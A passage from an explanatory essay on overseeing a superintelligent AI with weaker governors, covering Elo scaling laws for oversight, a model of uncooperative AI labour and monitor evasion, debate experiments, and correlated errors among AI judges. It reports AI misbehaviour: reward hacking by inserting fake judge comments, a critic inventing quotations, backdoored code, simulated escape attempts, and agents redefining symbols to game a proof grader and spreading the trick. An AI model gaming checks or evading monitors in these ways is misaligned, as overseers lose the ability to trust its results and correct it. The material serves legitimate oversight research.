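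The pricing experiments suggest that a smaller version of the central system wouldn't be different enough. Pairing a language model with a much simpler program that learned by trial and error disrupted coordination the most. The simpler program couldn't interpret the language model's attempts to coordinate, and prices stayed within 2% to 8% of the competitive level. A governor from another developer, with other training data and another design, should also be less likely to collude or to share the central system's mistakes. But if the central system is the most capable model in existence, a developer has to accept a less capable governor to get one that isn't a copy.

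## Models of whether oversight keeps up with capability

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) tries to measure how quickly a weaker governor fails as the capability gap between it and the system it governs grows.

### Rating the overseer and the system it watches

They treated oversight as a game between a "Guard", which oversees, and a "Houdini", which tries to get past it. Both receive ratings on the Elo scale, which chess players use. If the Guard's rating is G and the Houdini's is H, the Guard wins with probability

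1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

Equal ratings give the Guard a 50% chance. A Guard that is 400 points behind wins one game in eleven.

These ratings measure skill at one particular game. For general capability, the researchers used scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. They then proposed a simple link between the two. Let g be a model's general rating and E its rating in the game:

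- E = E₁ if g is at or below some threshold g₁
- E = E₁ + α(g − g₁) if g is between g₁ and a second threshold g₂
- E = E₂ if g is at or above g₂

A model whose general capability is below g₁ can't play the game at all. Between g₁ and g₂, each extra point of general capability adds α points of skill at the game. Above g₂, more capability adds no skill, as in noughts and crosses, where two perfect players always draw.

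All three stages appeared in a counting game. Players take turns adding one to four to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The models wrote programs to play the game. Their results rose with general capability, then levelled off among models that had found the winning strategy, which is to start with 1 and then bring the total to 6, 11, 16 and 21.

A low limit on how well any system can evade oversight would greatly help a weak governor, because a superintelligence could then evade it no better than a much less capable system. Checking formal proofs comes close to having such a limit, but most oversight is less clear-cut, so Engels and colleagues tested four games that are closer to typical oversight.

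### Four oversight games

In the party game Mafia, five villagers try to work out which player is secretly killing them. The villagers were the Guards, and greater general capability helped them more than it helped the killer.

In the debate game, the judge was the Guard and the debaters were the Houdinis. More capable judges did better on most sets of questions. More capable debaters did not, which is unsurprising because a debater can win only if another loses.

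In Backdoor Code, by contrast, the Houdini gained more from general capability than the Guard did. The Houdini altered a working program so that it passed its usual tests but gave a wrong answer on one input the Houdini chose, and the Guard looked for signs of tampering. More capable models wrote working backdoors more often, but their working backdoors were no more likely to fool the Guard. The Houdini's advantage might therefore stop growing once models can write a working backdoor almost every time.

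In the fourth game, Wargames, the Houdini played an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, and the Guard played the monitor trying to contain it. A third model narrated five simulated months and then decided whether the AI had escaped. More capable Guards did better, while more capable Houdinis gained little. The narrator tended to reuse story elements. In 12% of the games, the AI was trying to manipulate a scientist called Dr Anya Sharma. It is hard to know how much the results reflect skill at containment and how much they reflect the narrator's storytelling patterns.

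### What happens at a gap of 400 points

If the capability gap is too wide for one step of oversight, developers could try several smaller steps. In nested scalable oversight, a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, because a model that gets past its overseer would go on to oversee the next model.

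Engels and colleagues estimated how often this would work with a total gap of 400 points, using the best number of steps for each game. The success rate was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. For comparison, US regulators want a nuclear reactor's core to be damaged less than once in 10,000 years.

At this gap, the overseer's success rate in debate is less than two percentage points above chance, since a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. According to the team's online summary of *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, success falls to nearly zero beyond a gap of about 1,000 points, but the paper itself predicts that debate will level off near 50%.

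No two models in the study were 400 points apart. General ratings ranged from 1,103 for a small Llama model to 1,377 for ChatGPT-4o, a difference of 274. The success rates therefore come from extending the fitted lines beyond the data, on the assumption that neither side reaches its ceiling. This leaves out what happens when a side does reach its ceiling, which is the part of the theory that would matter most for a superintelligence.

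The models are also old. Most of the games took place between February and April 2025, and no current leading model played in them. Arena, as the website is now called, gives its top model, Gemini 4 Carbon, a rating of 1,527. The difference between this and 1,377 doesn't measure 20 months of progress, because ratings on the site have shifted. In October 2025, LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview* gave a version of ChatGPT-4o a rating of 1,440. The ratings also record which answers people like, which is only a rough guide to capability. The study still offers a method that anyone with access to current models could repeat.

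### Why more layers help only up to a point

The following example uses the formula of Engels and colleagues, but the numbers are an illustration and not results from their study. Suppose the central system is 400 points more capable than the first trusted overseer, and the game favours overseers, so that an overseer facing an equally capable system has a 300-point advantage. Suppose also that each point of general capability is worth one point in the game. With n equal steps, the chance that all of them succeed is

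[1 + 10^((400/n − 300)/400)]^(−n).

| Steps | Capability gap at each step | Success at each step | Success at every step | The same, with no advantage for the overseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 36% | 36% | 9% |
| 2 | 200 | 64% | 41% | 6% |
| 3 | 133 | 72% | 38% | 3% |
| 4 | 100 | 76% | 33% | under 2% |

Splitting the gap makes each step easier but adds another chance to fail. Going from one step to two is worthwhile here because the overseer moves from 100 points behind to 100 points ahead. After that, the gains are too small to offset the added risk. Even with no gap, the overseer's 300-point advantage would let it succeed only 85% of the time at each step. With ten steps, the chance that every step succeeds falls to 13%.

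Engels and colleagues proved that if overseers have no advantage at equal capability, the best number of steps is one, whatever the size of the gap. They also found that when the overseer's advantage is overwhelming, the best number is the total gap multiplied by ln(10)/400, or about 2.3 steps for a gap of 400 points and 8.6 for a gap of 1,500. The choice of task therefore matters more than the number of steps, because wide gaps can justify long chains only in games that strongly favour the overseer.

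Multiplying the steps together assumes that they are independent, which nobody has tested on a real chain. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) reports that errors remain correlated even between models from different families. Such dependence could raise the chance that the whole chain succeeds. If the four steps in the table always succeeded or failed together, that chance would be 76% instead of 33%. Dependence could also lower it, since a small, unnoticed flaw at one step might weaken the overseer at the next.

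A simpler arrangement has several judges review the same answer in sequence. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) proves that if each judge sees only the text the previous one passed on, no later judge can draw a distinction that was missing from what the first one saw. An extra judge can add information only if it receives something new, such as a record of the documents behind each claim.

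A less visible assumption is that a system beaten in one game is fit to be the next overseer. A Guard that spots a backdoor in a program hasn't shown that the model that wrote it will be honest when it becomes the overseer. The Houdinis also misbehaved because the researchers told them to, and a model that had learned to deceive during training might deceive differently.

Even a good chain of oversight has to keep working as developers release new models. If each round of oversight carries a probability p of losing control, and a round takes place every τ years, the chance of still having control after t years is (1 − p)^(t/τ). With a 10% risk per round and a round every six months, that chance drops below half after three and a half years.

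### When oversight improves too

The Elo study takes the capability gap as given, but in practice people can put more effort into oversight research. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), a mathematical study of runaway AI progress, includes an example in which the extra effort is not enough for oversight to keep up with capability.

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) models AI capability (A), oversight capability (S), and the share of research labour that goes to oversight (θ). In its example, that share rises with capability according to θ = 1 − 1/√A, and oversight improves at a rate of θA/S. This shift is just enough to prevent an explosion in capability. If A and S both start at 1, then by the time capability has grown 10,000-fold, 99% of the labour goes to oversight, but oversight has improved only about 140-fold. Oversight lags because, by assumption, each doubling of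 oversight capability makes the next percentage gain four times as hard.

These numbers are illustrative, not measured, and oversight research might be much easier than in this example. But the example shows that a large budget for oversight doesn't guarantee that it keeps up with capability if progress in oversight research gets harder quickly enough.

### Cooperative and uncooperative AI labour

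EleutherAI, an AI research group, published a more detailed model in 2026, written mainly by David Johnston. It covers the AI labour used to build more AI, including the monitors, and divides that labour into cooperative and uncooperative. Uncooperative labour involves misbehaviour that a more mature audit would flag and that tends to carry over to later systems. For example, an AI that prepares training data might make the next AI system harder to correct. The model counts labour by task, so a single AI system can contribute both kinds.

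Cooperative AI and human developers sometimes produce uncooperative systems by accident, which Johnston calls leakage. A stock of detect-and-fix coverage counteracts leakage through the monitors, audits, filters and corrections that deal with known kinds of misbehaviour. A competing stock, evasion, represents what this coverage misses. Evasion grows when uncooperative AI works on hiding, and whenever AI systems become larger and more automated, because this makes them harder to watch.

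Let u be the uncooperative share of AI labour, c = 1 − u the cooperative share, and h human labour relative to AI labour. Let b be misbehaviour that people have documented but not fixed, s fixed misbehaviour, and e evasion. The central version of the model, in simplified notation, is as follows.

- O = (b + s)/(b + s + e) is the share of misbehaviour that monitoring covers.
- X = s/(b + s + e) is the smaller share that developers have fixed.
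- G = k(c + h) + ru is the new uncooperative work before any fixing, from leakage and self-propagation.
- F = c + h + ru − δXG is total new production, minus the work that fixing destroys.
- u′ = γ[(1 − X)G/F − u] moves the uncooperative share towards its share of new production.
- h′ = −h shrinks the relative weight of human labour as AI labour grows.
- b′ = m(c + h)/F − ρb − b adds newly documented problems and subtracts those that developers fix.
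- s′ = ρb − s adds the fixed problems.
- e′ = p + amu/F − e adds the difficulty that comes with growth and the results of deliberate hiding.

The term subtracted at the end of each of the last three lines represents dilution, because old coverage and old tricks count for less as AI labour expands.

| Parameter | Central value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| k, leakage | 0.062 | Worked back from an estimate that 5% of AI labour is now uncooperative |
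| r, self-propagation of uncooperative labour relative to cooperative labour | 1 | Assumed to be equal |
| ρ, rate of fixing documented problems | 1.27 | How fast known misbehaviour declined across Anthropic's models |
| a, advantage of evasion over monitoring | 2 | Judgement |
| m, productivity of monitoring | about 1 | Assumes that documenting and fixing now proceed at the same rate |
| p, new difficulty that comes with growth | about 1 | Assumes that monitoring would cover half of misbehaviour in the long run if cooperative labour stayed dominant |
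| δ, share of intercepted work that is lost | 0.7 | Rough guess from how often developers block outputs and how often they retrain |
| γ, speed at which new systems replace old ones | 1.75 | Pace of major model releases |

A prime means change per unit of growth in AI labour, not per year. Johnston assumes that faster AI progress speeds up both pools equally, so the pace of progress cancels out of the equations. This assumption is reasonable if AI does nearly all the monitoring and fixing, but too optimistic for a governance layer that also relies on committees, courts and human operators. These won't work ten times faster just because AI does.

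### Why the central case settles at 25%

The model starts with five units of human labour for every unit of AI labour, based on a guess that AI speeds up AI development by about 20%. Human labour dilutes the uncooperative share. If that labour became negligible tomorrow, 100 units of AI labour would generate 5 units of uncooperative work from the existing pool and 5.9 from leakage. Developers would fix 28% of this. Once the destroyed work is subtracted from the total, about 8% of new production would be uncooperative, up from 5%.

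The uncooperative share therefore rises as AI takes over the work. More uncooperative labour produces more evasion, and the share of misbehaviour that monitoring covers drops from a half to about a third. The uncooperative share levels off near 25%. At that level, 100 units of labour generate about 29.6 units of uncooperative work, and fixing removes only 19% of it. That leaves 24 units out of a total of 96, so the share stays at 25%.

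Johnston treats anything above 10% as a high-risk outcome and admits that the exact line is somewhat arbitrary. The central case is far above that line because ordinary accidents accumulate faster than developers fix them, not because of one bad model or a sudden takeover.

Any one of four changes would bring the result below 10%.

- Leakage from AI labour falls to about half the central estimate.
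- Uncooperative labour propagates itself less than 70% as effectively as cooperative labour.
- Developers put about three times as much effort into monitoring, or monitoring turns out to be that much easier.
- Developers fix documented problems about six times as fast.

Fixing problems faster soon stops helping on its own. Even at extremely high speeds, it can reduce the uncooperative share only to about 8%, because problems have to be found before they can be fixed. Better human work doesn't prevent failure in the central case either, because its effect disappears as the human share of labour shrinks.

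The result is even more sensitive to changes for the worse. In the companion post *Can we build an early warning system for loss of control to AI?*, Johnston reports that raising self-propagation by 3–4% leads to a full takeover. If half of AI labour were uncooperative, the central values would make 49.2% of new production uncooperative, so the uncooperative share would have only a weak tendency to fall. A slight change in one parameter is enough to remove that tendency.

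Nobody has measured this parameter. Johnston describes the current amount of self-propagation as "almost none", but he calibrates the model as if all of today's misbehaviour propagated itself, because he expects self-propagation to become more common. If only a tenth of today's misbehaviour did, uncooperative labour in the model would end up at about 1.5% and the danger in the central case would disappear. In a shorter explainer, *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, EleutherAI says the most important thing to understand is the change that will come when misbehaviour no longer needs human help. Johnston says in the companion post that he doesn't put much weight on the model's outputs as predictions.

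Other simplifications make safe outcomes more likely in the model. Corrections never hit cooperative work by mistake, and uncooperative AI hides from the monitors but never attacks or captures them. Self-propagation stays constant, whereas in reality a new way for misbehaviour to spread might emerge and remain open for months. Johnston ran the model many times with different parameters, and the uncooperative share stayed below 10% in 35% of the runs. Letting self-propagation and leakage fluctuate reduced that proportion of runs to between 20% and 29%.

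The model's largest omission for a governed superintelligence may be the capability gap between the system and its monitors. Evasion in the model depends only on how much labour goes into it and on a fixed advantage, a. Labour from thousands of mediocre systems counts the same as labour from one system that its monitors can't understand. A superintelligence might be so good at hiding that a was far above 2, or it might make the monitors equally good, and the model doesn't predict which.

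### How quickly things go wrong

Johnston uses parity, when AI contributes as much to AI development as people do, as a reference point. Under the central estimates, parity comes about a year after the start, and nothing special happens then. In the central case, the uncooperative share passes 10% about 1.4 years after parity, when AI labour is ten times human labour, and reaches 20% more than five years after parity.

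Most bad outcomes in the varied runs come sooner. Of the runs that end above 20%, half cross that level within about 1.4 years of parity and a quarter within five months. The slowest quarter take more than three years. These times assume that AI labour keeps doubling every five months.

The decline is smooth because the parameters don't change during a run. *AI 2027*, a scenario of how people might lose control of AI, includes a sudden break between one model generation and the next. Johnston represented this as a jump in leakage to 0.9. Observed misbehaviour then rises sharply before it falls, because new uncooperative systems need time to develop ways to hide. With leakage that high, monitoring and fixing would both have to become 30 times as effective to hold the uncooperative share to just over 10%.

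A gradual failure can be harder to notice than a sudden one. In the varied runs, the chance of a good outcome rises from 35% to 60% if observed misbehaviour at parity is no higher than it is today, and falls to 29% if it is higher. But for every good run, there is a bad run whose observed misbehaviour stays within two percentage points of the good run's indefinitely. Low observed misbehaviour is therefore not proof that a governance layer is working, though a high level can justify an alarm.

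### The prediction that found support

One of the model's predictions already has some evidence. If monitoring improves, auditing an old AI model again with newer tools should reveal more misbehaviour than the original audit found. When Anthropic releases a new model, it publishes scores for misaligned behaviour from an auditing toolkit called Petri, often including older models for comparison. EleutherAI followed the same models through successive reports and found that their scores tended to rise as the toolkit and the AI judges changed.

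This rise supports the idea that audits miss things, but it is weak evidence for the rest of the model, because any theory in which audits get better would predict it too. We can't infer from it whether leakage is 6% or 3%, or whether misbehaviour will become able to spread. Johnston also predicts that observed misbehaviour will start to rise faster as AI takes over more of its own development, unless developers change their policies. Such an acceleration would be stronger evidence, especially if researchers also found misbehaviour passing from one AI model to another.

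The scores might also have risen because newer versions of the detector raise more false alarms. A reader of the companion post pointed out that a detector can become more sensitive and less precise at the same time. To rule this out, auditors would have to track how often each new version flags harmless behaviour. They would also need the old models, the old audits and a record of the work the models were doing, which is why EleutherAI recommends that developers keep all three.

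## Experiments with AI and human overseers

Johnston's model relies on an assumption about how well monitors work, because nobody can yet measure this for a system smarter than everyone watching it. Researchers can run a more modest test, in which a more capable AI advises a weak judge on questions the researchers already know the answers to, and count how often the judge is right. The choice of comparison matters a great deal, because a judge who does better with the AI's help than without it may still do worse than one who simply believes whatever the AI says.

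### Weak models judging stronger ones

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used large language models (LLMs) as both debaters and judges. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro debated questions with two possible answers, taken from nine tests of subjects such as reading, mathematics and logic. The judge was the same model or a weaker one, such as GPT-3.5. The paper mainly compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. Debate beat consultancy on all nine tests.

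Beating consultancy is an easy test for debate, because the adviser in consultancy is wrong so often. A harder test is whether the judge does better with a debate than alone. Debate passed this test on the reading tasks, where only the debaters could see the article, though it did no better than giving the judge the article. On the other tasks, the judge had the same information as the debaters, and debate gave a weaker judge little or no advantage. So debate was much better at passing on facts the judge lacked than at making up for weaker reasoning.

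The researchers also let the adviser choose which answer to defend, which is closer to how a central system would behave. A lone adviser then convinced judges equally often whether its answer was right or wrong. When a second model argued against the chosen answer, judges noticed many more of the wrong answers and accepted slightly fewer of the right ones, which would usually be a good trade for a governance layer.

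*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when debate helps. In its version of debate, one model solves a problem and defends its solution, a critic agrees or disagrees, and a weaker judge decides whether the solution is correct. In the comparison condition, the judge hears only the defence. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual logic puzzles.

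| Task | Stronger model | Judge | Problems the stronger model solves alone | Problems the judge solves alone | Change in the judge's score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
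| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

The score averages the judge's performance on correct solutions with its performance on incorrect ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. The three large gains came mostly from the judge approving fewer incorrect solutions.

The results depended on whether the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and on whether the judge checked the critic's objections. In the two pairings without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge at telling solutions apart. The judges also did much less checking of their own once a critic had spoken, and treated the objection as a statement to summarise. The gap in problem-solving ability doesn't explain the results, because a gap of 8.5 percentage points went with a gain of 14 in the first row, while a gap of 13 points went with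 no gain in the second.

Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings can't establish a rule, but a developer could measure both conditions before relying on a particular governor. A very capable critic should easily meet the first condition. The second requires objections that a weaker judge can check, such as an input on which the program fails. A warning about a plan's distant effects rarely comes in a form that such a judge can check.

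### People as judges

Human judges have gained more consistently from debate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19. Half accepted the scientific consensus on the disease and half were sceptical of it. Two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides with references to sources, and the judges could question them. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single adviser assigned to a random side, accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%.

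The single adviser, GPT-4o arguing without an opponent, misled judges most when it defended a wrong answer to a judge who had started with the correct one. This happened in 140 sessions, and only 49% of those judges still had the correct answer at the end, even though GPT-4o is far from a superintelligence.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose little-known topics and arranged for roughly half the judges to start with a false belief, for example that supersonic airliners never existed. They collected judgements from 507 people across five experiments. Judges improved from 41.3% to 57.6% after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, but did not improve with a single adviser.

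This is a real gain, but tossing a coin would give 50%. An operator who was right about 58% of disputed switching plans would add little safety to an electricity grid. Groups did somewhat better. When the researchers combined several people's answers and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

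The same debates had mixed effects on AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, which could be chance, and that of the small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72% to below 48%. The larger models got most answers right without the debates, so they had less room to improve than people did. Still, the difference is a reason to be cautious about using AI judges as stand-ins for people in such experiments, as Kenton and colleagues did in 2024, or replacing human judges with AI ones because debate works for humans.

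### Checking that does no better than trust

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reported the most hopeful early result. People who talked to an unreliable chatbot answered difficult questions better than either the chatbot or the people did alone. This looked like successful oversight because the people seemed to be using the model's knowledge while filtering out its mistakes.

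Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found a less encouraging explanation. On factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the chatbot did worse than those who didn't. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the chatbot's word on the rest. This strategy works only if people know things the AI doesn't, and they would know few things that a superintelligence didn't.

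In two new studies, Recchia and colleagues used questions that participants were unlikely to be able to answer. The questions covered law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The researchers told participants that the AI was right most of the time but not always. It was right on 75% of the questions.

In the first study, 192 people scored 55% alone and 71% after talking to the model. They would have done better by accepting its answer every time. Some first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This made no clear difference overall, but those people did better on the questions the model got wrong.

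The second study gave people much more time. 106 freelancers were each paid at least $840 to work through 48 questions, with about 20 minutes of online research per question, or 16 hours in total. Those who saw only the AI's answer and its reasoning got 74% right, and those who also received the AI's suggestions for what to investigate got 73%. Both groups did about as well as they would have by accepting every AI answer. Their research also made them more confident in the AI's answers, even the wrong ones.

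A governor can be useful without improving overall accuracy. If the freelancers caught some of the AI's mistakes but rejected about as many of its correct answers, their accuracy would hardly change, yet a grid company might accept losing several good plans to stop one disastrous one. That tradeoff is possible only if the company's people are more likely to reject bad plans than good ones, and the growing confidence in wrong answers is a reason to doubt that they would be.

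### Training a system against its judge

The debaters in these studies were already trained models following instructions. A developer might also use a governor's verdicts to train the central system, which would then get many thousands of attempts to find what the governor overlooks. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of training in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which one model's judgements serve as another's reward, and reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task well.

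Researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about two thirds of the problems. The trained model played both Alice, who wrote solutions, and Bob, who criticised them. The judge gave eight verdicts on each solution. If six favoured Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. The researchers used an answer key only to monitor the training's progress.

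When Alice trained without Bob, her rewards kept rising while her answers got worse. She learned to insert fake comments from the judge, and by 30% of the way through training she was doing this about 90% of the time. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

With Bob as critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when she was trained directly on the answer key. Debate therefore closed 45% of the gap between the other two methods. More usefully, it kept accuracy near its peak. Without an answer key, a developer wouldn't know when to stop training, so a method whose accuracy falls after peaking is dangerous to use.

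The researchers also had to restrain the critic, Bob. He won almost every debate by being verbose when he could write at any length, so they limited critiques to 150 words. The limit also stopped him from explaining subtle errors properly. One version of his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, but he earned rewards only when the judge rejected a solution, and he learned to quibble over details anyway. He invented quotations when the researchers deliberately weakened the judge.

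Rewards also overrode bad instructions. When the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers, Alice soon learned in training to ignore the instruction, because correct answers won more often. Economists would expect both results. They mean that anyone building a governance layer can predict little from an AI critic's written mandate about how it will behave after training on a different incentive.

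### Experiments need an answer key

Researchers need the right answers to count a judge's mistakes, so these experiments can include only questions that people or simple programs can already settle. A governed superintelligence would matter most on questions that nobody else can settle. Researchers imitate the gap in ability between overseer and AI by choosing judges who lack expertise, information or time. That is a reasonable substitute for a modest gap, but a layperson facing an expert's argument can ask other experts, and people overseeing a superintelligence would have no such experts to ask on those questions.

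In the 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues, the judge and the model it judged also had similar designs and training data. The researchers warn that people overseeing a superhuman AI might fail in qualitatively different ways than the judge did. Most of the dishonest debaters, like the Houdinis, lied because someone had told them to.

Experiments on current models can show that an arrangement is bad more reliably than they can show that it is good. If a mediocre system can fool a governor, a more capable one probably can too. But a governor that withstands every argument from today's models has not been tested against arguments that only a superintelligence could find. The 2024 study found that stronger debaters made judges somewhat more accurate, which is encouraging, but Engels and colleagues put a judge's success at barely above chance for a gap of 400 points. Neither study included a system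 more capable than the best humans.

### Three governors with one blind spot

If one governor is unreliable, a developer can use several. How much this helps depends on whether they fail on the same cases.

Suppose three governors each miss 10% of bad actions, and any one of them can block an action. If their misses are independent, the chance that a bad action gets past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%.

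Now suppose that half of each governor's misses come from a shared blind spot, a type of bad action that none of them detects. These actions make up 5% of all bad actions. On the other 95%, each governor misses independently with probability p. Each still misses 10% overall, so 0.05 + 0.95p = 0.10, and p is about 5.3%. The chance that all three miss a bad action is 0.05 + 0.95p³, or about 5%.

| Governors | Bad actions that all of them miss, if independent | The same, with the shared blind spot |
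|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 5.0% |

Out of 10,000 bad actions, 10 would get past three independent governors, and about 500 would get past three that share the blind spot. When governors share it, adding more after the second hardly helps, but it does add false alarms. If each governor wrongly blocks 5% of harmless actions, independently of the others, three together block 14%.

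The 5% figure also depends on bad actions arriving at random. A central system that had discovered the blind spot could limit its proposals to actions inside it, and all of them would pass.

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. Some hoped to make critical systems safe by having separate teams write the same program and combining the outputs by vote. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether radar signals justify launching an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million random cases.

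The programs were individually very good, and six never failed. But at least two failed together on 1,255 cases, and eight failed at once on two of those cases. Shared failures were far more common than they would have been if the programs had failed independently. People working separately had made equivalent mistakes, often because parts of the problem were hard for everyone. Having different people write the programs therefore doesn't guarantee that their errors will differ, and AI models have much more in common than those students did, since developers train them on much of the same text.

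### AI judges that make the same mistakes

Two good governors will agree most of the time even if they have nothing in common. If each is right on 90% of cases, they are both right or both wrong on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of cases by chance. A standard measure of shared error therefore counts only agreement beyond that level:

k = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

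In the blind-spot example, two governors are both right or both wrong on 90.5% of bad actions, so k = (0.905 − 0.82)/0.18, or about 0.47. The value would be 0 if their errors were independent and 1 if they always failed together.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined this measure to count two different wrong answers as disagreement and to account for each model's confidence. They applied it to 130 models, comparing each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. All of these models are now old, and the cause of the correlation is unclear. If the trend has continued, the most capable models available as governors would also be the least independent.

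Similarity also affects how models judge one another. Earlier studies found that AI judges favour their own output, so many developers use a different model as the judge. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the answers of 39 others and found that judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like theirs, even after controlling for those models' accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, with 51% correct against 41%.

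A judge model that shares a misconception with the system it grades will grade the resulting mistake as correct. In a governance layer, this has much the same effect as the collusion that economists worry about, even without any loyalty between the models or intent to deceive.

Using governors from different companies may help less than it appears to. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions about real events, and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction when something unlikely happens, so the figures overstate how far the models share avoidable flaws.

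Changing the type of model may not be enough either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared how well language models and decision models, which are cheaper and faster AI judges, mark work against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even at higher effort. Some of these "errors" may reflect the human markers' unwritten conventions or disagreements, and the study could not separate the possible causes.

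Diversity among AI judges still has some value. Carro and colleagues put judges on panels and gave them opposing beliefs about the topic, with a majority of one. On panels of seven copies of the same model, accuracy fell from 50.9% before discussion to 48.1% after. On panels of seven drawn from a mixture of models with different assigned backgrounds, it rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. Judges in the minority on the uniform panels gave up a correct answer more often than a wrong one, and the reverse was true on the mixed panels. Going from three judges to seven did not significantly change accuracy. A developer with a fixed budget would probably do better to pay for one governor that is really different than for several more copies of the one it has.

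### A hundred agents and an unread complaint box

Independent governors are useful only if somebody acts on what they find. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, six Google DeepMind researchers asked 100 AI agents to prove 71 hard mathematical conjectures, to see how such a large group would collaborate. The agents all ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, each with its own mathematical persona, and wrote their proofs in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. They could post on a public board, message each other and study every accepted proof in a shared library.

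The agents' instructions forbade cheating and warned that the system would detect it, but the automatic grader was the only safeguard. In the first hour the agents solved 37 problems honestly. Then one of them got stuck and discovered that the grader allowed it to redefine the symbols in a conjecture, which made an unproved statement trivially true. The grader didn't detect the change because the wording of the conjecture stayed the same. The system automatically added each fake proof to the library, where other agents learned the trick. Within half an hour they had "solved" the remaining 34 problems.

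The mistake was in the surrounding program that decided what an agent was allowed to submit, not in the proof checker itself. As with the proof-checking gatekeeper, the trusted base included more than the part that checked the mathematics.

Nine percent of the agents exploited the flaw without hesitation, and another 5% refused at first but joined in later. One of these decided that the threat of punishment "now appears to be a bluff" after watching others cheat freely. Sixty-two percent never noticed what was going on. The remaining 24% resisted, although nobody had asked them to police the others. One audited the library and alerted its peers. Another confirmed that the trick worked, declined to use it, published a warning and filed a bug report. Some organised a boycott or demanded that the organisers take credit away from the cheats.

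The agents sent their complaints through a channel they thought reached the organisers, but nobody read the messages until the researchers saw them after the run had ended. In Bovens's terms, the agents had supplied the information, but no forum could question anyone or impose consequences. Someone reading the complaints during the run could have paused it and checked the suspect proofs.

Agents that reported cheating were partly defending their own interests, because credit for each problem went to whoever submitted a proof first, and the cheats were taking credit that honest agents might have earned. An agent assigned to monitor a central system might have no such stake, so the result doesn't show that about a quarter of AI agents would willingly report wrongdoing. The result also complicates the worry that copies of a model will act alike. Given different personas, copies of one model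 variously cheated, stood by or reported the cheating, though most of them overlooked the same fraud.

The library spread the cheating but also let honest agents discover it. The researchers thought that fixing each flaw in the grader would always leave the organisers one step behind. They drew on Elinor Ostrom's work on how communities govern shared resources, and argued for rules that participants help to make, with graduated sanctions.

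How far agents follow a bad example seems to depend on the model. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) placed agents in 420 teams with a peer who was silent, honest or dishonest. Overall, 63% of agents cheated with a silent peer, 56% with an honest one and 66% with a dishonest one. DeepSeek V4 Pro changed most, from 45% with an honest peer to 98% with a dishonest one. In this experiment, the choice of model made more difference than having an honest peer. Two Claude models never cheated in any condition, while GPT-5.6 Sol always did and never read its peer's message.

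### People who stop checking

In the grid example, a disputed plan goes to a human operator, who is supposed to notice what the AI governors missed. This is less likely because of automation bias, people's tendency to assume that a machine is right and to give too little weight to evidence that it isn't.

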